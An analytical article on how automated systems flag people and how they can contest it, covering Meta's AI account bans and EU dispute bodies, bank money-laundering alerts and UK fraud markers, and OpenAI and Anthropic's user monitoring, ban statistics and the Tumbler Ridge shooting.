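Athenia Rodney has spent 17 years running JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Hackers took control of her Meta accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, reports that Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US consumer protection agency and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. If the hackers did post such material, the flag correctly identified it, and the mistake was holding Rodney responsible.

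In a 2025 case that the BBC reported and Slashdot quoted, a human moderator reportedly checked a man's Instagram ban in June and confirmed it. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and told him, "We're sorry we've got this wrong". Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later but not his Instagram account.

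Even a well-known political account can disappear by mistake. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta's handling of the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technological glitches. The Board said Meta's safeguards against mistakes should have caught the error, according to *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (IANS, 2026). The Board also asked why the account was not in Cross-Check, a programme in which people review decisions about high-profile accounts before Meta acts on them.

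Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her accounts in March 2026 for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never said which post was the problem. Constantin calls the ban wrongful, but an outsider cannot easily be sure without seeing the post.

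Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, recounts that Meta closed her appeal within minutes. Meta told her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules", so she had no specific accusation to answer, whether or not the ban was correct. She could reach only AI chatbots, which could not resolve the problem.

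More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. In 2025, hundreds of users around the world told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. These numbers show that many people could not get an answer, but they don't measure how many of the bans were mistakes.

### Does the new AI make fewer mistakes?

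In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for more of its rule enforcement and rely less on outside moderation companies. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta also launched an AI assistant that can tell people why the company removed their content and how they can appeal. Months later, Meta laid off thousands of staff, including people who judged accounts and handled appeals.

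Constantin describes the March plan as giving AI more power over both bans and appeals, but Meta said in its announcement that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account bans. That is not a promise that a person will read every appeal, and Meta did not explain what the key role would be.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the New York Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence that the new tools are bad. But for these five users, the relevant comparison is between the new tools and the old ones, and Roberts's figures compare the new tools with human staff. His statement about the older tools also doesn't explain why the users' appeals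 failed.

The 13% figure could even be true if the new tools ban more innocent people. "Mistakes" might mean only wrong bans, or it might include violations that the reviewer misses. Suppose that staff and a new tool each check the same 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 break the rules:

| | Staff | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Violators banned | 700 | 770 |
| Violators missed | 300 | 230 |
| Innocent accounts banned | 100 | 118 |
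| All mistakes | 400 | 348 |

In an invented example, a tool catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but bans 18% more innocent people (118 instead of 100). If "mistakes" meant only wrong bans, the tool would ban 87 innocent people. This difference shows why Meta would have to publish wrong bans and missed violations separately.

A proper test would start with a random sample of accounts, including some that the monitor had cleared. Staff, the older tools and the new tools would each assess the same accounts. Independent reviewers would then decide which accounts had broken the rules, without knowing what anyone else had concluded. Meta would need to report results for each rule, since a tool that is good at spotting scams may be poor at recognising child exploitation. In one early test, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review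 teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. That figure is so far from the overall 13% that results probably vary widely between rules.

The test would also have to cover bans, not just posts. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision at the end of June 2026 averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's figure was more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025, and better tools may be part of the reason it rose. But Meta measures precision for the content it removes, combining the work of people and machines, so the error rate for bans could be much higher or lower.

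A system that does well in tests can still fail in daily use. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta reported that its error rate otherwise stayed steady that quarter, but anyone who wrongly lost an account during that period would have needed an effective appeal to get it back.

 

### The Oversight Board's first account case

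Meta itself referred the case that the Board decided on June 4, 2026. In 2025 it had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta did not review them promptly, so the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed only a post that insulted her. After the second, it found the threats and disabled the account, which was also close to its strike limit. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but only by stopping the owner from livestreaming.

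The Board upheld the ban as the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe, but warned that this was not "a blanket endorsement" of how Meta bans accounts. It was concerned about due process for both the journalist and the account's owner. She remained at risk while Meta failed to act, and someone without her connections would have had no recourse. Faster action would also have given him more chances to change his behaviour. The Board found that Meta lacked a clear framework for deciding what counts as egregious, so two reviewers could reach different results from the same facts. Meta also had no option for a long but temporary suspension in serious cases with mitigating circumstances.

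More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. They came largely from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong, and most had little to do with threats against journalists. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted anything like it. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription advertised as including round-the-clock support, and still got no meaningful help. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, and the Board acknowledged that much of this evidence was anecdotal.

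In response, it proposed principles for Meta and other platforms:

- Publish the number of strikes that leads to each penalty, including a permanent ban.
- Tell people which rule they broke, and whether automation or a government request played a part.
- Keep the reasons and the appeal process open to people who have lost access to their accounts.
- Let people explain in writing why the ban is wrong, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
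- Report how many accounts the platform bans under each single-violation rule, and how many it bans for accumulated strikes.

The Board added that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs the same decision through the same automated process. AI could still be used in appeals to assess new information, such as the user's explanation or evidence of a hack. But a user whose appeal closes within minutes cannot tell whether any person or system considered it.

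None of this binds Meta, because the Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision and promised a formal response after a review, according to The CSR Journal's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Company for Lack of Transparency*. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that Meta expected to take two months. It was unclear whether Meta would change anything substantial, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026).

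On December 2 the Oversight Board announced another account case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The case concerns an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and whose name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer judged that the picture broke the rules. In February 2026 Meta applied a severe strike and disabled the account. The owner did not appeal to Meta.

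The new case may clarify when a name or picture justifies a ban, but it is poorly suited to addressing the complaints in the 750 comments. Meta referred both of the Board's account cases, and people made the decisive judgment in each. Neither case involves a user who unsuccessfully appealed an automated ban. In its June decision, the Board said it could not take such complaints directly from users under its charter.

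### From a statement of reasons to an outside body

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to contest bans whether or not Meta chooses their case. When a platform removes content or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, explains that the platform must also tell the user about three ways to object: complaining to the platform, going to an out-of-court dispute body or going to court.

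An internal complaint is free, and the platform re-examines its own decision. The law does not allow it to decide the complaint by automated means alone. EU data protection law has a separate right to a human decision. Notebookcheck reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most commonly about platforms restricting accounts, content or services without properly explaining why. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings, several of them over missing reasons or how platforms handled complaints.

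The 165 million contested decisions that the European Commission counted went through this internal step, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Pingen (2026) notes in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users can contest removals, suspensions and reduced visibility this way, so the 30% is not a reversal rate for bans alone.

The overturn rate also varies by platform. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the platforms' filings for the second half of 2025 that they reversed, at least in part, 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard calls this the closest thing to a self-graded error rate that the law provides, but like any overturn rate, it leaves out decisions that nobody contested.

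Users who lose an appeal to the platform, or who do not want to rely on the platform, can go to an independent dispute body. National regulators have certified nine such bodies in eight EU countries. The platform pays for the procedure, while users pay nothing or a small fee. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court.

Few people take their case to an out-of-court dispute body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Many users may not know that these bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, complains that platforms have made no progress in informing users about them.

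### What happened to 14,000 requests

Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, published in May 2026, shows how few led to a review of the evidence:

| Account disputes by the end of March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests from users | More than 14,000 |
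| Within the centre's scope | More than 5,000 |
| Decided after seeing the content | Fewer than 150 |
| Decided in the user's favour after seeing the content | About 50 (35%) |

To review a ban, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but in most cases the platform does not send it. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Some platforms said they could not find the post, although the user had provided all the information the centre and the platforms had agreed was necessary. Others sent only the short description from the user's profile. In some cases, platforms argued, wrongly in the centre's view, that the law did not cover bans for repeated violations.

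The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said in Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* that platforms often blame "operational limitations". This may be partly true, as Eder and colleagues also found that some platforms struggle to trace a decision through their own systems. But platforms sent the content in about a third of the removed-post disputes that the centre decided, compared with under 3% of the account disputes within its scope. A platform that permanently bans someone should at least be able to find the post that justified the ban.

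The 35% covers only the cases the centre judged, so it is not an error rate for all bans. If the centre judged those cases correctly, about 50 of the 5,000 disputed bans were wrong and about 100 were right. Without evidence about the others, the share of wrong bans among the 5,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 98%. Platforms also influenced which cases the centre could review, because they supplied the evidence. They may have sent evidence for the bans that were easiest to defend, or only for the cases that were easiest to find.

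The last post may also be the wrong thing to check when an account is banned for accumulated strikes. That post could clearly break the rules even though several earlier strikes were mistakes, or the last strike could be wrong even though the earlier ones were enough to justify a severe penalty. A reviewer would need the account's full history of violations to judge such a ban.

### Why a default win may change nothing

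If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 of these across all types of dispute in the year to March 2026, or 72% of its decisions. Roughly 5,000 appear to have been about accounts, judging by the centre's figures for other disputes.

The user wins without anyone reviewing the post or finding that the ban was wrong. The platform can ignore the decision, and the centre often does not learn whether it did. A user who then goes to court has no finding about the post to show a judge. Many users write to the centre in frustration after waiting weeks or months for a result that does not restore their account.

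The platform also has little incentive to cooperate. If it sends nothing, it formally loses the case but can keep the ban. Sending the post risks a decision explaining why the ban was a mistake. Repeated refusals could draw regulators' attention, and platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are discussing common standards, but the delay harms the user in the meantime.

Appeals can work when the centre decides them on the evidence. A Romanian user contested a TikTok ban for hate speech. The centre saw the post, found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike. TikTok reported that it had done both.

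How often platforms follow decisions depends heavily on the company. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found that TikTok ended up handling content as it recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in around 13%. These rates include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. The figures cover many types of dispute, not just bans. The article by Eder and colleagues has five authors, two of whom work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but the gap between the two companies is too large to dismiss for that reason.

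Default decisions also distort the overturn rates that dispute bodies and platforms publish. Appeals Centre Europe decided against the platform in 59% of the disputes in which it saw the content, including disputes about harmful posts that the platform had left up. Counting default decisions would raise the figure to 88%. Maynard's figure for all dispute bodies, 85.5% against the platforms, probably includes many default decisions, so it probably overstates how often independent reviewers examined a case and found the platform wrong.

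### Accusations of child abuse material

Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, although many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said Meta had wrongly accused them of offences involving it. The centre also excludes hacked accounts, so an EU resident in Rodney's position would be outside its scope for both reasons. Other dispute bodies set their own limits, but a Hungarian one has also rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hack.

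These cases are hard to review because the centre normally asks the platform for the content, and in most countries it is a crime to send or possess this material without special authorisation. But an outside reviewer could still identify some wrong accusations without seeing the image. The platform could provide login records showing whether a stranger had taken over the account, or confirm that it had a trained specialist look at the image instead of relying on a match or a model's score.

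Meta can ban an account for a single violation of this kind, and the person may also lack an effective internal appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that people can appeal its decisions "unless there are extreme safety concerns", but does not specify which accusations qualify.

An accusation can also reach the police. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's services sent more than 2 million reports about child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes such reports to the police. That total does not show how many reports were mistaken or led to a ban. Someone whom Meta wrongly reports may have to clear their name with the police as well as recover their account, and a default decision would not help with either.

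## Bank alerts that the customer may not be told about

Banks also report customers to the authorities, but they usually may not tell the customer. Someone whose payment is stopped or whose account is closed may never learn that a monitoring system flagged them. Some of this secrecy is justified because a money launderer who is warned can move the money. But it can also keep an innocent customer from giving a simple explanation.

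### From a payment to a report

Banks have to look for signs of money laundering but cannot check every transaction by hand, so the first screening usually relies on fixed rules. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that ran incoming transactions through 70 to 100 such rules. A rule might pick out an account that receives a large sum and transfers it out the same day. A transaction that fits a rule produces an alert, the banking term for a flag.

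The bank was also testing a machine-learning model that gave alerts from some of the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100 for how unusual they were. In one version of the test, the bank closed the lowest-scoring alerts automatically, and a separate team checked the closed cases. In the other, the score only helped decide which alerts staff looked at first. In both versions, the model scored only alerts that a rule had already raised, so its scores could prevent an investigation but not trigger one.

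An analyst reviews each remaining alert and either dismisses it or sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. British banks send these to the National Crime Agency, and American banks send them to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The bank may also restrict or close the account. If a British bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, it can ask the agency for consent to go ahead and hold the payment while it waits.

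### How many alerts and reports are useful

Analysts dismiss over 90% of alerts according to *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, and 95–98% according to *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021). *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) gives a figure of over 98% for some systems. These papers took their figures from earlier publications, so the figures are rough estimates for the industry. They suggest that roughly 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report. Researchers in this field often call the share of dismissed alerts the "false positive rate", but it is the share of flags that are wrong.

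Learned models can reduce needless reviews. In a trial at the Norwegian bank DNB, a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of the suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025). The model in the 2021 paper removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the genuine ones. If a bank had 1,000 alerts, 30 of them genuine, a model that performed this well would leave 194 false alerts and about 27 genuine ones. About 88% of the remaining alerts would still be false, and the bank would miss about three genuine cases.

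Even a "genuine" alert means only that an analyst found the transaction suspicious. Nobody has established that the customer committed a crime. A model trained on analysts' decisions can therefore repeat their mistakes, as Amsterdam's model could repeat those of its investigators.

The police could tell banks which reports were useful, but GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a review by the US Congress's auditor, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't record this, so FinCEN cannot pass it on to banks. There is no reliable figure for the share of reports that investigators use. GAO did find that they open only a small percentage of American cash transaction reports. But banks must file those for any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, so that percentage is a poor guide to how often investigators use suspicious activity reports.

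Britain has better figures on results. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* count 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, more than four-fifths of them from banking. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) counts 57,666 requests for consent. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that those requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, including account freezes, or fewer than four for every 100 requests. Investigators may have lacked the time or evidence to act on the others, so those were not necessarily false alarms.

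The reports help in some cases. A British government analysis, *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report*, found that they helped the authorities deny suspected criminals £230.4 million of assets in the year ending 2023, which was 36% of the total value denied that year. A small number of reports could account for the whole sum, though, and the analysis does not show how many of the others were about innocent people.

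### What the bank may not say

American law forbids a bank to disclose a suspicious activity report or any information that would reveal that one exists. The British offence of tipping off is narrower. *Tipping off* (2021) explains that, under section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff commit an offence if they reveal that someone has made a report and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. This applies even if the report was an internal one to the bank's designated officer. *Part 7 Money Laundering* (2019) gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison.

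A separate part of the offence covers revealing an investigation. The Court of Appeal first considered it in *R v Osmond*, a case about a solicitor and a long-standing client. *When ‘Everyone Knows’ Doesn’t Cut It*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the fact that an investigation is well known does not entitle a professional to tell a client about an undisclosed part of it. It made no difference that the information had come from the investigators. A bank employee who told a customer about an investigation, assuming the customer already knew, would be taking a serious risk.

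FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators in September, defends the secrecy of these reports on the grounds that disclosure could alert suspects, undermine investigations, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file them. Banks also keep their alert thresholds secret to stop criminals from staying just below them, although *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) notes that some bank insiders have helped criminals.

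The secrecy harms customers who have an innocent explanation. Suppose a woman sells her late father's car for £9,000 and sends the money to her brother the same day. A rule flags the account because the money arrived and left so quickly. The sales receipt would probably settle the matter, but she will not think of sending it if the bank tells her only that it is closing her account.

The bank could ask her about the £9,000. According to FinCEN's statement, the secrecy covers the report, not the transactions behind it. An American bank may discuss dates, amounts and the people involved, ask where the money came from, and tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. It may do this even if an informed customer could guess that there was a report, as long as the bank does not reveal that one exists.

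Banks and others had asked the regulators to clarify the rules, which suggests that uncertainty had made some banks more secretive than the law required. But the statement only explains what banks may say. It does not require them to say it, so a bank that worries about a breach can still give no explanation.

### How a customer got his fraud markers removed

The customer has a better chance of contesting a fraud marker, which is separate from a report to the authorities. British banks and lenders share these markers through a database run by Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation. Someone with a mistaken marker can lose their bank account and be unable to open another, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*. The service settles disputes between customers and financial firms, free of charge to the customer.

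One of the Financial Ombudsman Service's published decisions is about Mr M, who said he could not get credit or a bank account. Zopa Bank had filed fraud-related markers against him, and the Service had to decide whether the bank had enough evidence for them.

Under Cifas's rules, a bank needs more than suspicion to place a marker against a customer. It must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, and its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". It does not have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, but the Financial Ombudsman Service explained in a case against TSB that a bank must show the customer acted deliberately. Someone who let stolen money pass through their account without realising it should not get a marker.

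Ombudsmen have not always described the standard of evidence in the same way. In the TSB case, the ombudsman also quoted a requirement that the evidence be good enough for the bank to confidently report the customer to the police. In a case against HSBC, the Financial Ombudsman Service noted that this part of Cifas's rules no longer mentions the police.

Another Zopa case shows why intent is hard to establish from bank records. Mr A, who was 18, opened an account in July 2025 to sell tickets. The next day he received £140 and spent it at once, and the sender disputed the payment almost immediately. Zopa closed the account and filed a marker. These facts could fit either a scam or an ordinary sale that went wrong. An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service initially thought it was a dispute between a buyer and a seller. The records show how fast Mr A spent the money but not whether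 he sent the ticket. Messages between him and the buyer would be much better evidence.

A customer can ask Cifas what information it holds about them. Mr K did so after his bank told him it would close his account, and he discovered that a different firm, VFS, had reported him for application fraud. VFS had received a finance application in his name with altered bank statements. Once Mr K knew the accusation, he could respond to it specifically. He told the Financial Ombudsman Service that he had never applied and that a fraudster had possibly reused documents from his earlier loan applications. But he learned of the accusation only after his bank had decided to close his account, so he could not respond before that decision.

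In Mr M's case, the ombudsman found that Zopa's evidence fell short of the "high bar" for a marker and ordered Zopa to remove any fraud-related markers it had filed in his name. The ombudsman awarded Mr M no compensation for the distress, because Zopa's evidence suggested that he might also have had a marker from another firm. If so, he would have had to contest that marker separately before he could expect normal access to banking.

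Removing a marker also does not give the customer their account back. An ombudsman ordered Halifax to remove a marker against Miss S for lack of evidence, but left the bank free to refuse her as a customer in future (Crewe, 2023). Other complaints fail, as when the Financial Ombudsman Service left a Santander customer's marker in place although he maintained that he was an innocent party.

### How often complaints succeed

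*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that firms filed more than 220,000 cases to the database in the first half of 2026, a record for the first six months of a year. The total includes victims of identity theft as well as accused customers. The more relevant category is "misuse of facility", which includes using an account to receive the proceeds of fraud. It had over 206,000 cases in 2025, up 43% in a year, according to Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud*. Gherson, a law firm that advises people with markers, says that more of them are asking for help, but this does not show what share of the markers are wrong.

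The ombudsman's general figures do not show this either. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports that the service upheld 30% of all complaints in the year to March 2026, down from 34% the year before. Those complaints cover every kind of financial product, and the rate changes with the mix of cases, so the rate for fraud markers could be much higher or lower. The service received 53,600 new cases between April and June 2026, according to its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*.

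Even a successful complaint can take months. In 2025/26, slightly more than half of the ombudsman's cases took longer than three months to resolve. Customers normally complain to the bank first, and Gherson's *Challenging a CIFAS marker* describes a further complaint to Cifas before the ombudsman. During this time, someone who can't open a bank account may struggle to receive wages or pay rent.

### The 2026 rules on closing accounts

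*The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require British banks to give 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. The bank must also explain how to complain to it and mention any right to go to the ombudsman. These rules apply only to contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so a customer who opened an account in 2020 still has the earlier, weaker protection.

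A bank does not have to send the customer any notice if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone has used or will use the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it cannot complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires. Where the bank does have to send a notice, any conflicting legal duty takes priority, which would include the ban on tipping off.

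The draft crime exception required a reasonable belief that the account was involved in serious crime. Banks and trade associations argued that this would be too difficult to meet, given the lower thresholds in financial crime law. The government accepted their argument, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination)* (2025), and made the exception easier to use. A bank may now close an account without notice on weaker evidence than it needs for a fraud marker.

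The lower threshold makes sense when a bank has to act quickly against a real criminal, but the same exception covers an innocent customer whose payment looks suspicious. The woman who sold the car could lose her account without notice if the bank had reasonable grounds to suspect her, even though it was wrong. She could still complain, but the bank would not have to send her the notice that explains how. The rules help customers most when a bank closes their account for a reason other than suspected crime.

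### Contesting evidence that the customer can't see

An independent reviewer can look at evidence that the bank does not show the customer. The Financial Ombudsman Service already does something close to this. In one case, a bank said that money it had sent to a Santander customer was fraudulent. When Santander followed this up, it learned of numerous other fraud reports, and the ombudsman could consider that information when deciding whether the marker was fair. A reviewer with this access can reject a marker based only on suspicion, without revealing details about the other people involved.

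The reviewer still needs to hear the customer's explanation. Someone who sees only the bank's file on the car sale would find a large payment that left the account within hours, and might agree with the bank. The reviewer could ask the woman what the £9,000 was for and request the receipt, without mentioning any report. Ideally, the bank would do this before closing the account. Gherson notes that ombudsmen consider whether a bank gave the customer a chance to explain before it filed a marker.

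British courts go further in some national security cases by appointing a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns. After seeing it, the advocate generally cannot discuss it with that person, and so may not learn of an innocent explanation. A special advocate would also cost far too much for a dispute over £140, but could be worth the expense when frozen accounts threaten to ruin a business.

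Secrecy could also end once it no longer protects an investigation. The British offence allows for this in principle, because it applies only when disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The American ban has no such condition. But a bank may not know whether an investigation is still going on, so the authorities would have to tell it when it could inform the customer.

None of these methods helps customers who do not know they have anything to contest. For them, an independent auditor with access to the bank's files and the power to order corrections could check a random sample of closures and markers. The auditor could ask some customers ordinary questions about their payments. The audit would also produce an estimate of how often banks are wrong.

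## AI companies that flag their own users

An AI company can read what its customers write, sometimes over months, and people confide in chatbots. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, both scan conversations, ban users who break their rules and report some of them to the police. Written words are better evidence of intent than payments, whose purpose a bank usually has to guess, but the same sentence can appear in a threat, a short story or an angry diary entry.

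### From a message to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a monitoring system that combines learned models, including language models that reason about what a user is doing, with fixed matching methods. These methods include lists of blocked terms and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The system also looks for patterns across conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone may not be harmless when it follows many similar ones.

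Under OpenAI's policy, a trained reviewer then reads the flagged material in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the reviewers as a tiny group that cannot keep up.

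OpenAI is also adding lighter penalties that need no reviewer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises an October announcement that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence. After several of these, OpenAI may pause the account. In November the company announced a similar warning for people who seem to be looking for child abuse material, with a 24-hour pause and removal of the flagged conversation. A parent wrongly warned after asking how abusers approach children might no longer have the text that would prove the mistake. The pause would probably also be over before anyone considered a complaint.

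OpenAI has published some evidence about one of its monitors, a machine-learning model that looks for child abuse images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the new version flags 48% fewer images than the old one and finds about as many abusive ones. That nearly doubles precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, but the estimate doesn't give the starting level. Precision could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 45% to 87%. At fal, a company that tried the model, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Some of the other 28% may have been abuse material already on a list.

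### What 11.4 million bans can and cannot show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. The latest figures, in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), are far higher than any it published before.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
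| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, but reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A single faulty rule that banned thousands of people could also explain much of the rise in reversals. The last column is only an approximate overturn rate, because Anthropic counts appeals received rather than appeals decided.

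If every reversal corrected a mistaken ban from the same period, at least 0.4% of the bans were wrong. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so no such minimum can be calculated for any particular kind of accusation. In August 2025, Anthropic described its bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, which covers things like violence and fraud. In its figures for the second half of that year, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The 11.4 million therefore include an unknown number of people whose only violation was signing up from an unsupported country. They may also include many automated accounts, whose owners would have little reason to appeal.

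According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Those banned under the usage policy can still export their data, so they can keep the conversations they want to rely on. The form goes to Anthropic's own safety team, and the EU law that lets banned Facebook users turn to an outside body covers only certain features of Claude.

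OpenAI also accepts appeals, which it says it reviews "to confirm the outcome". That wording is unfortunate, because a review is supposed to be able to change the outcome. OpenAI's October announcement did not give the number of bans. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including bans or error rates.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the number of reports of child abuse material they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a learned model that looks for new material. These totals don't show how many reports were correct.

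### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school and then herself, the German broadcaster DW reported. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its monitoring tools had flagged chats describing gun violence, and staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). They decided against it. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting,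 as the RCMP confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The automated monitor flagged her account, a person reviewed it, and OpenAI judged the chats serious enough for a ban but not for a police report. The ban did little to protect anyone. Although OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, it discovered her second account only after her name became public.

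Knowing what happened in February makes the decision in June look worse than it may have looked then. Judging it fairly would require reading the chats and knowing how many other users had written similar things and harmed nobody. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The public therefore can't tell whether the reviewers overlooked clear evidence or applied a strict rule to vague evidence. It is also not known whether a police visit in June would have prevented an attack eight months later.

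OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. By the time of O'Leary's letter, the company had changed its rule on reporting users. In August 2025 it was willing to report "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Al-Sibai. Under the new rule, the risk still has to be imminent and credible, but the user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if the company found it now.

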